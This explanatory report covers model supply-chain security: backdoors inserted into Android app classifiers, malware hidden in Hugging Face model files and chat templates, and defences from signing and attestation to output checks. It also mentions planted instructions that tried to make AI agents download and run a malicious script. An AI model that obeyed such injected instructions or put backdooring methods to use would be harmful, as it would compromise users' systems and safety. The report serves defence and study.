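*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, while 24.3% used no third-party models. Using a third-party model, as the camera maker does, is therefore common, although the camera maker does not fine-tune its model.

It is harder to establish how often benchmark scores decide which model people use. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of what practitioners get from benchmarks, recorded 10 cases in which a benchmark result directly determined a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and 2 in which it had no effect. These may be counts of remarks rather than people, and not every decision was about choosing a model. Scores seem to matter to many practitioners, but the counts don't show what share rely on scores alone.

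AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that people typically trust a model if its output on a sample looks right. AISLE is a security company promoting its own platform, so its claim is weaker evidence than a survey.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* also includes interviews with Hugging Face users about how they select models and what makes them trust one. The interviewers ranked users by the number of models they had contributed, then contacted the top 50 paying members and the top 50 regular users. Participants had each contributed between 4 and 2,500 models, so they probably knew more about checking a model than a company downloading its first classifier would.

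Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. Code in 5,040 GitHub projects mentioned 3,757 of them, or 22%. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 projects and was the base for 24 fine-tuned models, only four of which had switched to the safetensors format.

Nguyen and colleagues then analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers loaded the flagged models. They found no code in the recurring patterns that verified a model's origin or removed unsafe content. Some developers had explicitly allowed the repository to run its own code on their computers. The method could have missed an unusual check in a single project, or one that a developer did by hand. A flag also doesn't prove that a model is malicious. For example, the most frequently mentioned flagged model was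 one of Hugging Face's own, which developers use mainly in automated software tests.

### Models taken from Android apps

Many phone apps contain the complete model, so researchers can extract it and study what developers deploy. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained models in the formats they were looking for. They tried to add a backdoor to the models and put the altered versions back into the apps. This worked in 54 apps, which then ran without crashing. Of these, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads.

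One of the 54 was a traffic-sign app. With the altered model, it read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign.

Li and colleagues call these 54 apps vulnerable because they could replace the apps' models, not because they found backdoors already in them. Of the 62 apps in which the attack failed, 34 had protection against modified copies. The other failures came mostly from limitations of the researchers' tool, such as file formats it could not read.

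The study's best-known figures come from separate tests. The trigger's 93.5% success rate is based on photographs from 30 volunteers. The accuracy loss of at most 1.4 percentage points is based on five standard image classifiers and 2,000 test pictures. That loss is within the margin of error for 2,000 pictures, about three points by Hoeffding's inequality.

This backdoor adds a small second network to detect the trigger. An inspector who knew the original design could notice the added network. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, reported no problems when Li and colleagues submitted the altered apps.

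In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) added backdoors to models without altering the networks' structure. They collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models from the 66 that contained any. For 11 of these models, they could work out the task and the labels well enough to gather suitable pictures. They retrained those 11 with a backdoor triggered by a change that differs for each picture and is hard for a person to see.

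| Model's task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 96.64 | 99.63 | 99.78 |
| Banknotes | 99.33 | 100.00 | 99.80 |
| Pneumonia | 90.06 | 85.26 | 99.74 |
| Average of all 11 | 91.22 | 91.15 | 96.38 |

Five of the 11 models became more accurate, including the traffic-sign model, so the backdoored version of that model would have scored higher on an acceptance test than the original. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models also learned from the ordinary pictures used in the retraining. The pneumonia model lost almost five points, and a user who knew its original score might have questioned the drop.

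Wei and colleagues also repeated the DeepPayload attack. Accuracy fell by more than 35 points on two standard networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, while the original study by Li and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.9 points on each. Other versions of the attack may therefore reduce accuracy more than the original study found.

Neither study tested whether the extracted models already had backdoors, so they don't measure how common backdoors are in apps. They show how easily someone could replace a deployed model if they could get the altered version onto the device. Wei and colleagues found that most of the 89 models were fine-tuned versions of MobileNet V1 or V2. A backdoor in a widely used copy of either could therefore spread to many apps if it survived fine-tuning.

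### Malicious code in model files

The documented attacks on users of model repositories involve ordinary malware. An accuracy test doesn't detect malware and may run it, because the user has to open the file to run the test. The main danger is pickle, a Python data format that many models use, because pickle files can contain commands.

In March 2026, a researcher found a Hugging Face repository presented as a version of the language model Qwen2. It contained only a 10-kilobyte pickle file, which had no real weights and would let an attacker control the user's computer remotely. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 108 downloads in three days. None of the site's scanners had flagged the file, though some had not yet run. An acceptance test would have rejected the file because it could not produce any answers, but by then the malicious code would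 already have run.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes weight files that, when loaded, searched the user's computer for sensitive information and contacted an outside server. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download the files.

In another case, attackers imitated OpenAI's model for removing personal information from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and other data. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, said the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository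 Typosquats OpenAI*. A user who took the download count as a sign of safety would have been misled, and the number of real victims is unknown.

Malware can also accompany a model that works properly. In November 2026, the security specialist Düzgün reported five malicious repositories after scanning 3.27 million on Hugging Face. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says users had downloaded them 2,428 times. In the best-understood case, attackers added a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the weights. They also changed the template that prepares the user's messages for the model, so that each reply began with a command that would start the program. The user had to run this command for the attack to work. In three other repositories, hidden instructions tried to make AI agents download and run a malicious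 script.

HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026), a Japanese summary of the same case, says that the attackers uploaded the first of these files on 14 November but did not change the template until 26 November. A user who ran acceptance tests between those dates would have seen normal replies, and could then have received the harmful template by downloading the model again. The summary also says that loading the new template was enough to run the malware, which contradicts the more detailed iXBT account.

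Software that is supposed to block untrusted code can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in a widely used library for loading models. A specially prepared repository could run code on the user's computer despite a safety setting meant to prevent this. Hugging Face fixed the library in May 2026, before researchers published the details in July.

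The weights can also hide malware, although the known example is an experiment. In *MalModel*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid malicious programs in the models of 24 of 58 Android apps, with an accuracy loss as low as 0.4%. They also had to change the software that loads the model to make it extract and run the hidden program.

These cases are difficult to turn into a rate. Düzgün's five repositories amount to about one in 650,000, but a scan misses repositories that the site has already removed and malware that the scanner doesn't recognise. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used lists thousands more models because it also includes files that could be unsafe without being malicious. Less is known about other sites. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners.

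### Known cases of backdoored weights

A limited search of reports up to November 2026 found no confirmed case of a provider publishing a model with a secret backdoor in its weights to harm users. AISLE writes that such an attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin that needed no secret trigger.

Scan results can be confusing because the database behind Nguyen and colleagues' study uses "backdoor" for hidden changes to a network's structure. That would include DeepPayload but not a backdoor that consists only of weights. Düzgün's tool checks files and templates without running the model, so it doesn't test learned behaviour either.

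An honest provider's model could also contain a backdoor from poisoned training data. Reese and colleagues describe large-scale poisoning of web data as theoretically feasible and increasingly practical. Their evidence comes from research demonstrations, so it does not show that such attacks have happened.

### Why backdoors could go unreported

For a backdoor to become a known case, somebody has to examine the right model, use a method that works, and publish the result. Suppose that a repository contains 100 backdoored models, that researchers examine 1% of all models, and that their method finds half of the backdoors it encounters. Each backdoored model then has a 0.5% chance of discovery, and the chance that nobody finds any of them is

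$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that an absence of known cases is weak evidence when few people look.

Those who do check for backdoors face unreliable detectors. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on public image classifiers and found that it flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The researchers assumed that all the models were clean and inspected the patterns it recovered to confirm that the alarms were false. These figures therefore measure false alarms and can't be used to estimate how many public models have backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner for language models that identified four of five backdoored models but also rated all 17 clean ones "suspicious".

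A working trigger could be a shortcut the model learned in normal training rather than a planted backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found 315 such shortcuts in models downloaded from the internet, while existing scanners found at most 65. To confirm an attack, an investigator would also need evidence of how the trigger got there, such as poisoned training data or an unaltered copy of the model. PoisonGPT was easy to confirm because its makers explained what they had done.

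Victims may not notice an attack either. If a camera misreads one stop sign, its owner will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and the company may never hear about it. Stolen passwords and unfamiliar programs are easier to notice, which may partly explain why the known cases involve malware.

Backdoored weights may also be rare because they are harder to profit from than malware. Malware can steal something from almost anyone who runs it. To profit from a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, an attacker has to expect someone to install the classifier on cameras, then place the trigger in view of those cameras. Many criminals would probably choose malware instead. This argument is weaker for an attacker with a specific target, such as an intelligence service that knows which model a company plans to use.

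A survey of randomly chosen models would give better evidence, but it would have to be large. If researchers examined 1,000 models with a perfect detector and found no backdoors, the upper limit on the backdoor rate would still be 0.3% by the rule of three, or nearly 10,000 of the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned. With a detector that finds half of all backdoors, the limit would be about twice as high.

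## Checking origin, integrity and computation

The camera maker can't rule out a backdoor in a classifier from an unknown account, but it can check with near certainty who released a file, whether a camera still runs that file, and whether a provider performed a calculation as agreed. None of these checks uses a test score as evidence of safety. Each depends on trusting somebody or something, often including the provider.

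### Hashes and signatures

A hash reveals a changed file only if the user has the correct hash. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it. Users may also overlook a mismatch, as they apparently did with a Caffe model in 2017.

A digital signature links a file's hash to the holder of a key. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a system for signing software. The signer signs the file's hash with a private key, and the user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the public key. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures that someone else made in their name.

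A model usually consists of several files, and a harmful change may leave the weights alone. Attackers on Hugging Face, for example, altered only the template that prepares a user's messages. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of a model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format. It lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list, which can include settings and datasets as well as weights. If a publisher had signed the original files, the change to the template would have invalidated the signature.

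The attackers in that case owned the repository, however, and could have signed the altered files themselves. The user therefore has to decide whose signature to accept. Sigstore's verification command requires the user to enter the expected signer's identity. The PoisonGPT model would have failed this check if the user had entered EleutherAI's identity, but it would have passed if the impostor had signed it and the user had copied the impostor's misspelled name from the download page.

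A valid signature proves to anyone with the signer's public key that someone with the matching private key signed these exact files. The user has to trust that the signer kept the private key secret. She also has to trust the signer's honesty and competence, because a malicious provider can sign a backdoored classifier as easily as a clean one.

The time needed to hash a model depends on its size. At 500 megabytes per second, a computer hashes a 20-megabyte sign classifier in 0.04 seconds and a one-terabyte language model in about 33 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing large models on the graphics processor and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that a change to one part doesn't require hashing the whole model again.

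### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated signing into Google's model hub, Kaggle, where a prototype signs models automatically when their authors upload them. But a signature made at upload can't show that the file is the one that came out of training, and an attacker who had taken over an author's account might also get a valid signature. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when a developer builds another model from the signed one.

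Fewer organisations check signatures automatically. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), publishers had begun signing models, but operators still had to set up the signature check for when their servers downloaded one. A tool from the Sigstore project can add this check before a model starts on a server. The camera maker would have to build an equivalent step into its production process.

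The provider's signature also stops being valid once the company compresses the classifier, because the converted file has a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem in language models a "verifiability gap". The company can add its own signature to the converted file and program its cameras to reject any file without it. To connect the converted file to the original, the company can record the exact version and settings of the conversion tool so another team can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This works only if the tool produces identical output every time.

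Recent industry guidance would extend signatures to information about how a model was made. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, which the group's governing board approved in September 2025, aims to make these records tamper-proof. Maruseac and colleagues say future signatures could cover the sources of the training data and the hardware used. CycloneDX is a published standard for listing a model's components and datasets. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not yet a standard, proposes a format for attesting every stage of a model's life, from training data to output.

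All of this guidance is voluntary, and a provider can sign a false description of its data. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) explores how publishers could use Sigstore to sign their models and prove properties of their datasets. Such a proof would help only if the property were relevant. Proof of a dataset's licence, for example, would not show whether its labels had been poisoned.

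### Fingerprints made from a model's answers

A user who can only query a model can't hash it. A provider that runs the classifier on its own server could publish the original model's hash and answer with a different model. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early way for users to detect this, using a behavioural fingerprint, which is a set of inputs and the original model's answers to them.

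Ordinary photographs revealed a backdoored model only about 10 to 20% of the time in the researchers' tests. PublicCheck instead creates pictures that the original model can barely classify. These pictures lie close to the boundary between two labels, which tends to move when the model's weights are altered. To make them, PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a program that converts a photograph into a compact code and can rebuild a picture from it. PublicCheck finds how much the code must change before the rebuilt picture gets a different label, then creates new pictures using changes of about that size.

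If $f$ is the original model and $s_1, \ldots, s_V$ are the pictures, the fingerprint records the labels $r_i = f(s_i)$. The deployed model $f'$ passes if

$$f'(s_i) = r_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

On CIFAR-10, PublicCheck detected backdoored models about 76% of the time with one picture, 97.9% of the time with two, and always with five. With five pictures, it also detected every model compressed by deleting weights, although compression had changed accuracy by less than two points. Each rate is an average over 1,000 random selections of pictures. However, the tampered models came from only three kinds of backdoor attack and one method of compression, so the 100% result doesn't guarantee that PublicCheck would detect other kinds of alteration.

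A dishonest provider might try to recognise the test pictures and send only those to the original model. One detector caught 91.2% of the test pictures made by an older method, which adds noise to individual pixels, but fewer than 2.3% of PublicCheck's. A check with five queries takes less than a second.

The user has to trust the independent server that creates the fingerprints. The model's developer gives this server the original model and some data resembling the training data. If the original already has a backdoor and the service runs it unchanged, then $f' = f$ and every label matches. PublicCheck can show a user that a service still runs the original model, but it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the original.

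The method's sensitivity makes it useful but also awkward for edge devices. Legitimate quantization can change the labels a classifier gives to inputs near a decision boundary, so the camera maker's compressed classifier would probably fail a check against the full-precision one. The company would need a fingerprint of the compressed version, but it already has that file and can hash it. PublicCheck would therefore be more useful for a classifier sealed inside a chip.

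### Attestation on edge devices

To check cameras already in use, the company needs attestation, in which the device produces cryptographic evidence of its own contents. The evidence usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the device's other software can't read or change. In a basic version, the company sends a random number, and the protected part returns a signed hash of the model and that number. Because the number is new each time, a compromised device can't reuse an old reply.

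Hashing a large model takes time, and hashing a random sample of it can miss small changes. For example, hashing 1% of the weights would miss a change to a single weight 99% of the time. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, designed a faster check for language models on edge devices:

1. The verifier, here the owner of the devices, sends a secret random seed and an input token to the device's protected environment.
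2. The protected environment temporarily changes a few hundred weights, which the seed determines.
3. The device runs the model once on the token.
4. The protected environment hashes and signs the output probabilities and the activity of the last hidden layer, then restores the weights.
5. The verifier makes the same changes to its own trusted copy, runs it on the same token and compares the hashes.

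The temporary changes prevent an attacker from preparing answers in advance with a clean copy of the model. An attacker could try to apply the same changes to a clean copy during the check, but Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that this would exceed the time limit.

TrustSeed detected all the deliberate attacks in its tests, including a backdoor that changed 2% of the weights. The table shows the time taken to hash the full model as a multiple of the time TrustSeed took.

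| Device | Model | Time for full hashing, relative to TrustSeed |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | RoBERTa | 11 times |
| Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | GPT-2 Medium | 7 times |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge) | RoBERTa | 11.6 times |
| Jetson AGX Orin (edge) | GPT-2 XL | 30 times |
| Desktop with graphics processor | RoBERTa | 41 times |
| Desktop with graphics processor | GPT-2 XL | 127 times |

The speed makes detection less certain. When Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped one bit in a randomly chosen weight, TrustSeed detected the change only about 70% of the time, and detection reached 100% only with seven flips. A full hash would have detected every change. One possible reason for the misses is that a single token uses only part of the model. In some language models, each token has its own row of weights, and a test with one token doesn't use the other rows. A backdoor confined to the row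 for a rare trigger word might therefore escape many rounds of checking. Alsharkawy and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack.

Apart from the gap just described, TrustSeed proves to the owner that a device still holds the model the owner installed. The owner has to trust the protected environment and their own reference copy. If that copy came from a malicious provider, the model on the device will match it, including any backdoor. The hashes match only if both computers produce exactly the same numbers, which different processors don't always do.

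*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for much smaller devices. The test board had 256 kilobytes of working memory, and its model took up about 76 kilobytes. For each individual result, the board can produce a signed proof that the expected code read the sensor, ran the intended model to completion and produced this output. The person checking the proof doesn't need to see the image, which protects the device owner's privacy.

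Over 100 runs, the protection added an average of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a calculation of about 1,161 milliseconds. The signed proof added another 230 milliseconds, or about 20%. Kiri and colleagues note that any design that signs its results would add a similar delay. Each image took 1.39 seconds in total. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about 19 metres in that time, so a dashboard camera would need a faster chip.

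VECODI protects against malware that has taken over the device's ordinary software, but not against physical attacks on the chip. It also treats the model provider as trusted. Kiri and colleagues reason that a provider has nothing to gain from forging results because "it can already choose M", where M is the model. If the provider chooses a backdoored classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the board will produce a valid proof of that result. The proof would still help an investigation by ruling out malware on the camera as the cause of the error.

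### Proving a score without showing the model

A provider may want to sell a classifier without revealing the weights until the buyer pays. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can convince the buyer that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The provider first publishes $c$, a cryptographic commitment similar to a hash, which binds it to one set of weights. It then proves the statement

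$$\text{“I know weights } \Theta \text{ that match } c \text{ and satisfy } \mathcal{A}(F_\Theta, D) \geq 0.95\text{.”}$$

If the proof is valid, the buyer knows that the committed model scores at least 95% on dataset $D$. The buyer has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but doesn't need to trust the provider's report of the score.

The proof has all the limits of the score. The provider can give a valid proof of a high score for a classifier that has a backdoor or has memorised $D$. The camera maker would gain nothing from such a proof, because it already has the weights and can measure the score itself.

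The commitment can solve the contamination problem if the buyer waits until the provider has committed to the weights, then reveals a private set of photographs and asks for a proof of accuracy on them. The provider can't train on these photographs without changing the model and breaking the commitment. The buyer should use each set only once, because the provider will then have seen it. As with any private test, the photographs still won't include the attacker's sticker.

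Providers can also prove that individual answers were computed correctly, but the added computing time is a larger problem there. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) describes proof-based systems as too slow for real-time use. It proposes comparing a service's answers with those of a small model running in a trusted execution environment, which detected up to 98% of attacks in the paper's tests. The small model learns to imitate the provider's model, so this method also depends on an honest provider.

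### Proving that training was correct

A provider could instead prove how it made the model. Suppose the user and provider agree on a training program. The program takes a training set $T$ and random numbers $r$, which may determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. The provider then proves that

$$\Theta = \text{Train}(T, r)$$

The proof must cover the training data $T$ and the random numbers $r$ as well as the program. If the provider can choose $T$ freely, it can include falsely labeled images of stop signs with stickers, train correctly on them, and give a valid proof. The user therefore has to fix the dataset in advance, for example by specifying its hash, and needs a reason to trust the data. Even if the data are clean, the provider can hide a backdoor in $r$ alone, as in the Fourier-feature construction.

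Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to deal with the random numbers. The user can supply them, the provider can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together. In the last method, each server commits to a secret number before it sees the others, and a fixed rule then combines all the numbers. For example, if three servers choose the digits 3, 9 and 4 and the rule keeps the last digit of the sum, the result is 6. If at least one server chose its digit at random, the result is random too, even if the other two worked together.

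Proving that the model was trained as specified takes the provider considerably more work than training it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it a more serious limit that this approach suits only users who need computing power and can specify everything else. Many users also pay for expertise, and the provider then chooses the data, the network design and the training method. A proof that the provider followed its own instructions offers little protection if it wrote them maliciously.

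The camera maker and the uploader of its classifier had not agreed on a training program. If the uploader later offered a proof, the company would still have to judge whether the data and the program were safe.

### Training the model or choosing who trains it

The company could train the classifier itself. It would then not need to rely on the unknown account, and it would have the training data and a reference model for later comparisons. Training a sign classifier takes far less computing power than training a large language model, so collecting and labelling photographs may cost more than the computing.

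Training in-house doesn't remove every source of backdoors. An attacker could have poisoned a public dataset that the company uses, and a tampered conversion tool or custom chip could add a backdoor after training. If the company saves money by fine-tuning a downloaded model, it still depends on an outside provider. To avoid this, it would have to train from random starting weights, which usually takes more data.

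Alternatively, the company could buy a classifier from a provider it can hold responsible. A contract could require the provider to sign every release, keep its training data and records, allow an independent audit, and pay for damage caused by a backdoor. The signature would be evidence, because the provider couldn't easily deny having released the file. An auditor could also find poisoned photographs that the company would never see if it received only the weights.

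A contract deters a malicious provider only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If the provider thinks the chance of discovery is one in 1,000, a penalty of 10 million dollars has an expected cost of only 10,000 dollars. Contracts work better against carelessness, because they give an honest provider a financial reason to check its data and protect its signing key. Even then, the provider might still miss a backdoor that someone else planted.

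### Limiting what a wrong answer can cause

The company can also reduce the harm from a backdoor without knowing whether the classifier has one. A misread stop sign could cause a crash if the car brakes or accelerates according to the label alone, but if the camera only displays a warning, the driver can still see the sign. The company could therefore allow the classifier to add warnings but never to override the driver or another safety system.

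The camera could catch some errors by comparing each label with a map of known signs or with the output of a classifier from an unrelated provider. Gu and colleagues' experiment with untargeted errors gives a rough idea of how much a second classifier might help. On signs with the yellow square, the backdoored network was right 1.3% of the time and the one without a backdoor 82.0%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 80.7% of those signs.

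The two classifiers were 86.4% and 90.0% accurate on ordinary signs, so they would have disagreed on between 3.6% and 23.6% of them. The camera would need a safe response to these frequent false alarms, such as showing no speed limit until the next clear reading. Running two classifiers also takes more computing power. The second classifier gives little protection if both providers started from the same backdoored base model, such as a tampered copy of MobileNet.

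The bank in the loan example can limit its losses from a backdoor by capping automatic approvals. Suppose it lets the classifier approve loans of up to 5,000 dollars, with at most 100 automatic approvals a day, and sends all other applications to an employee. Someone with the backdoor key could obtain no more than 500,000 dollars a day through automatic approvals. If the bank can't afford that loss, it can lower either limit, though its employees would have more applications to review. The limits apply even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable, as long as software separate from the classifier enforces them.
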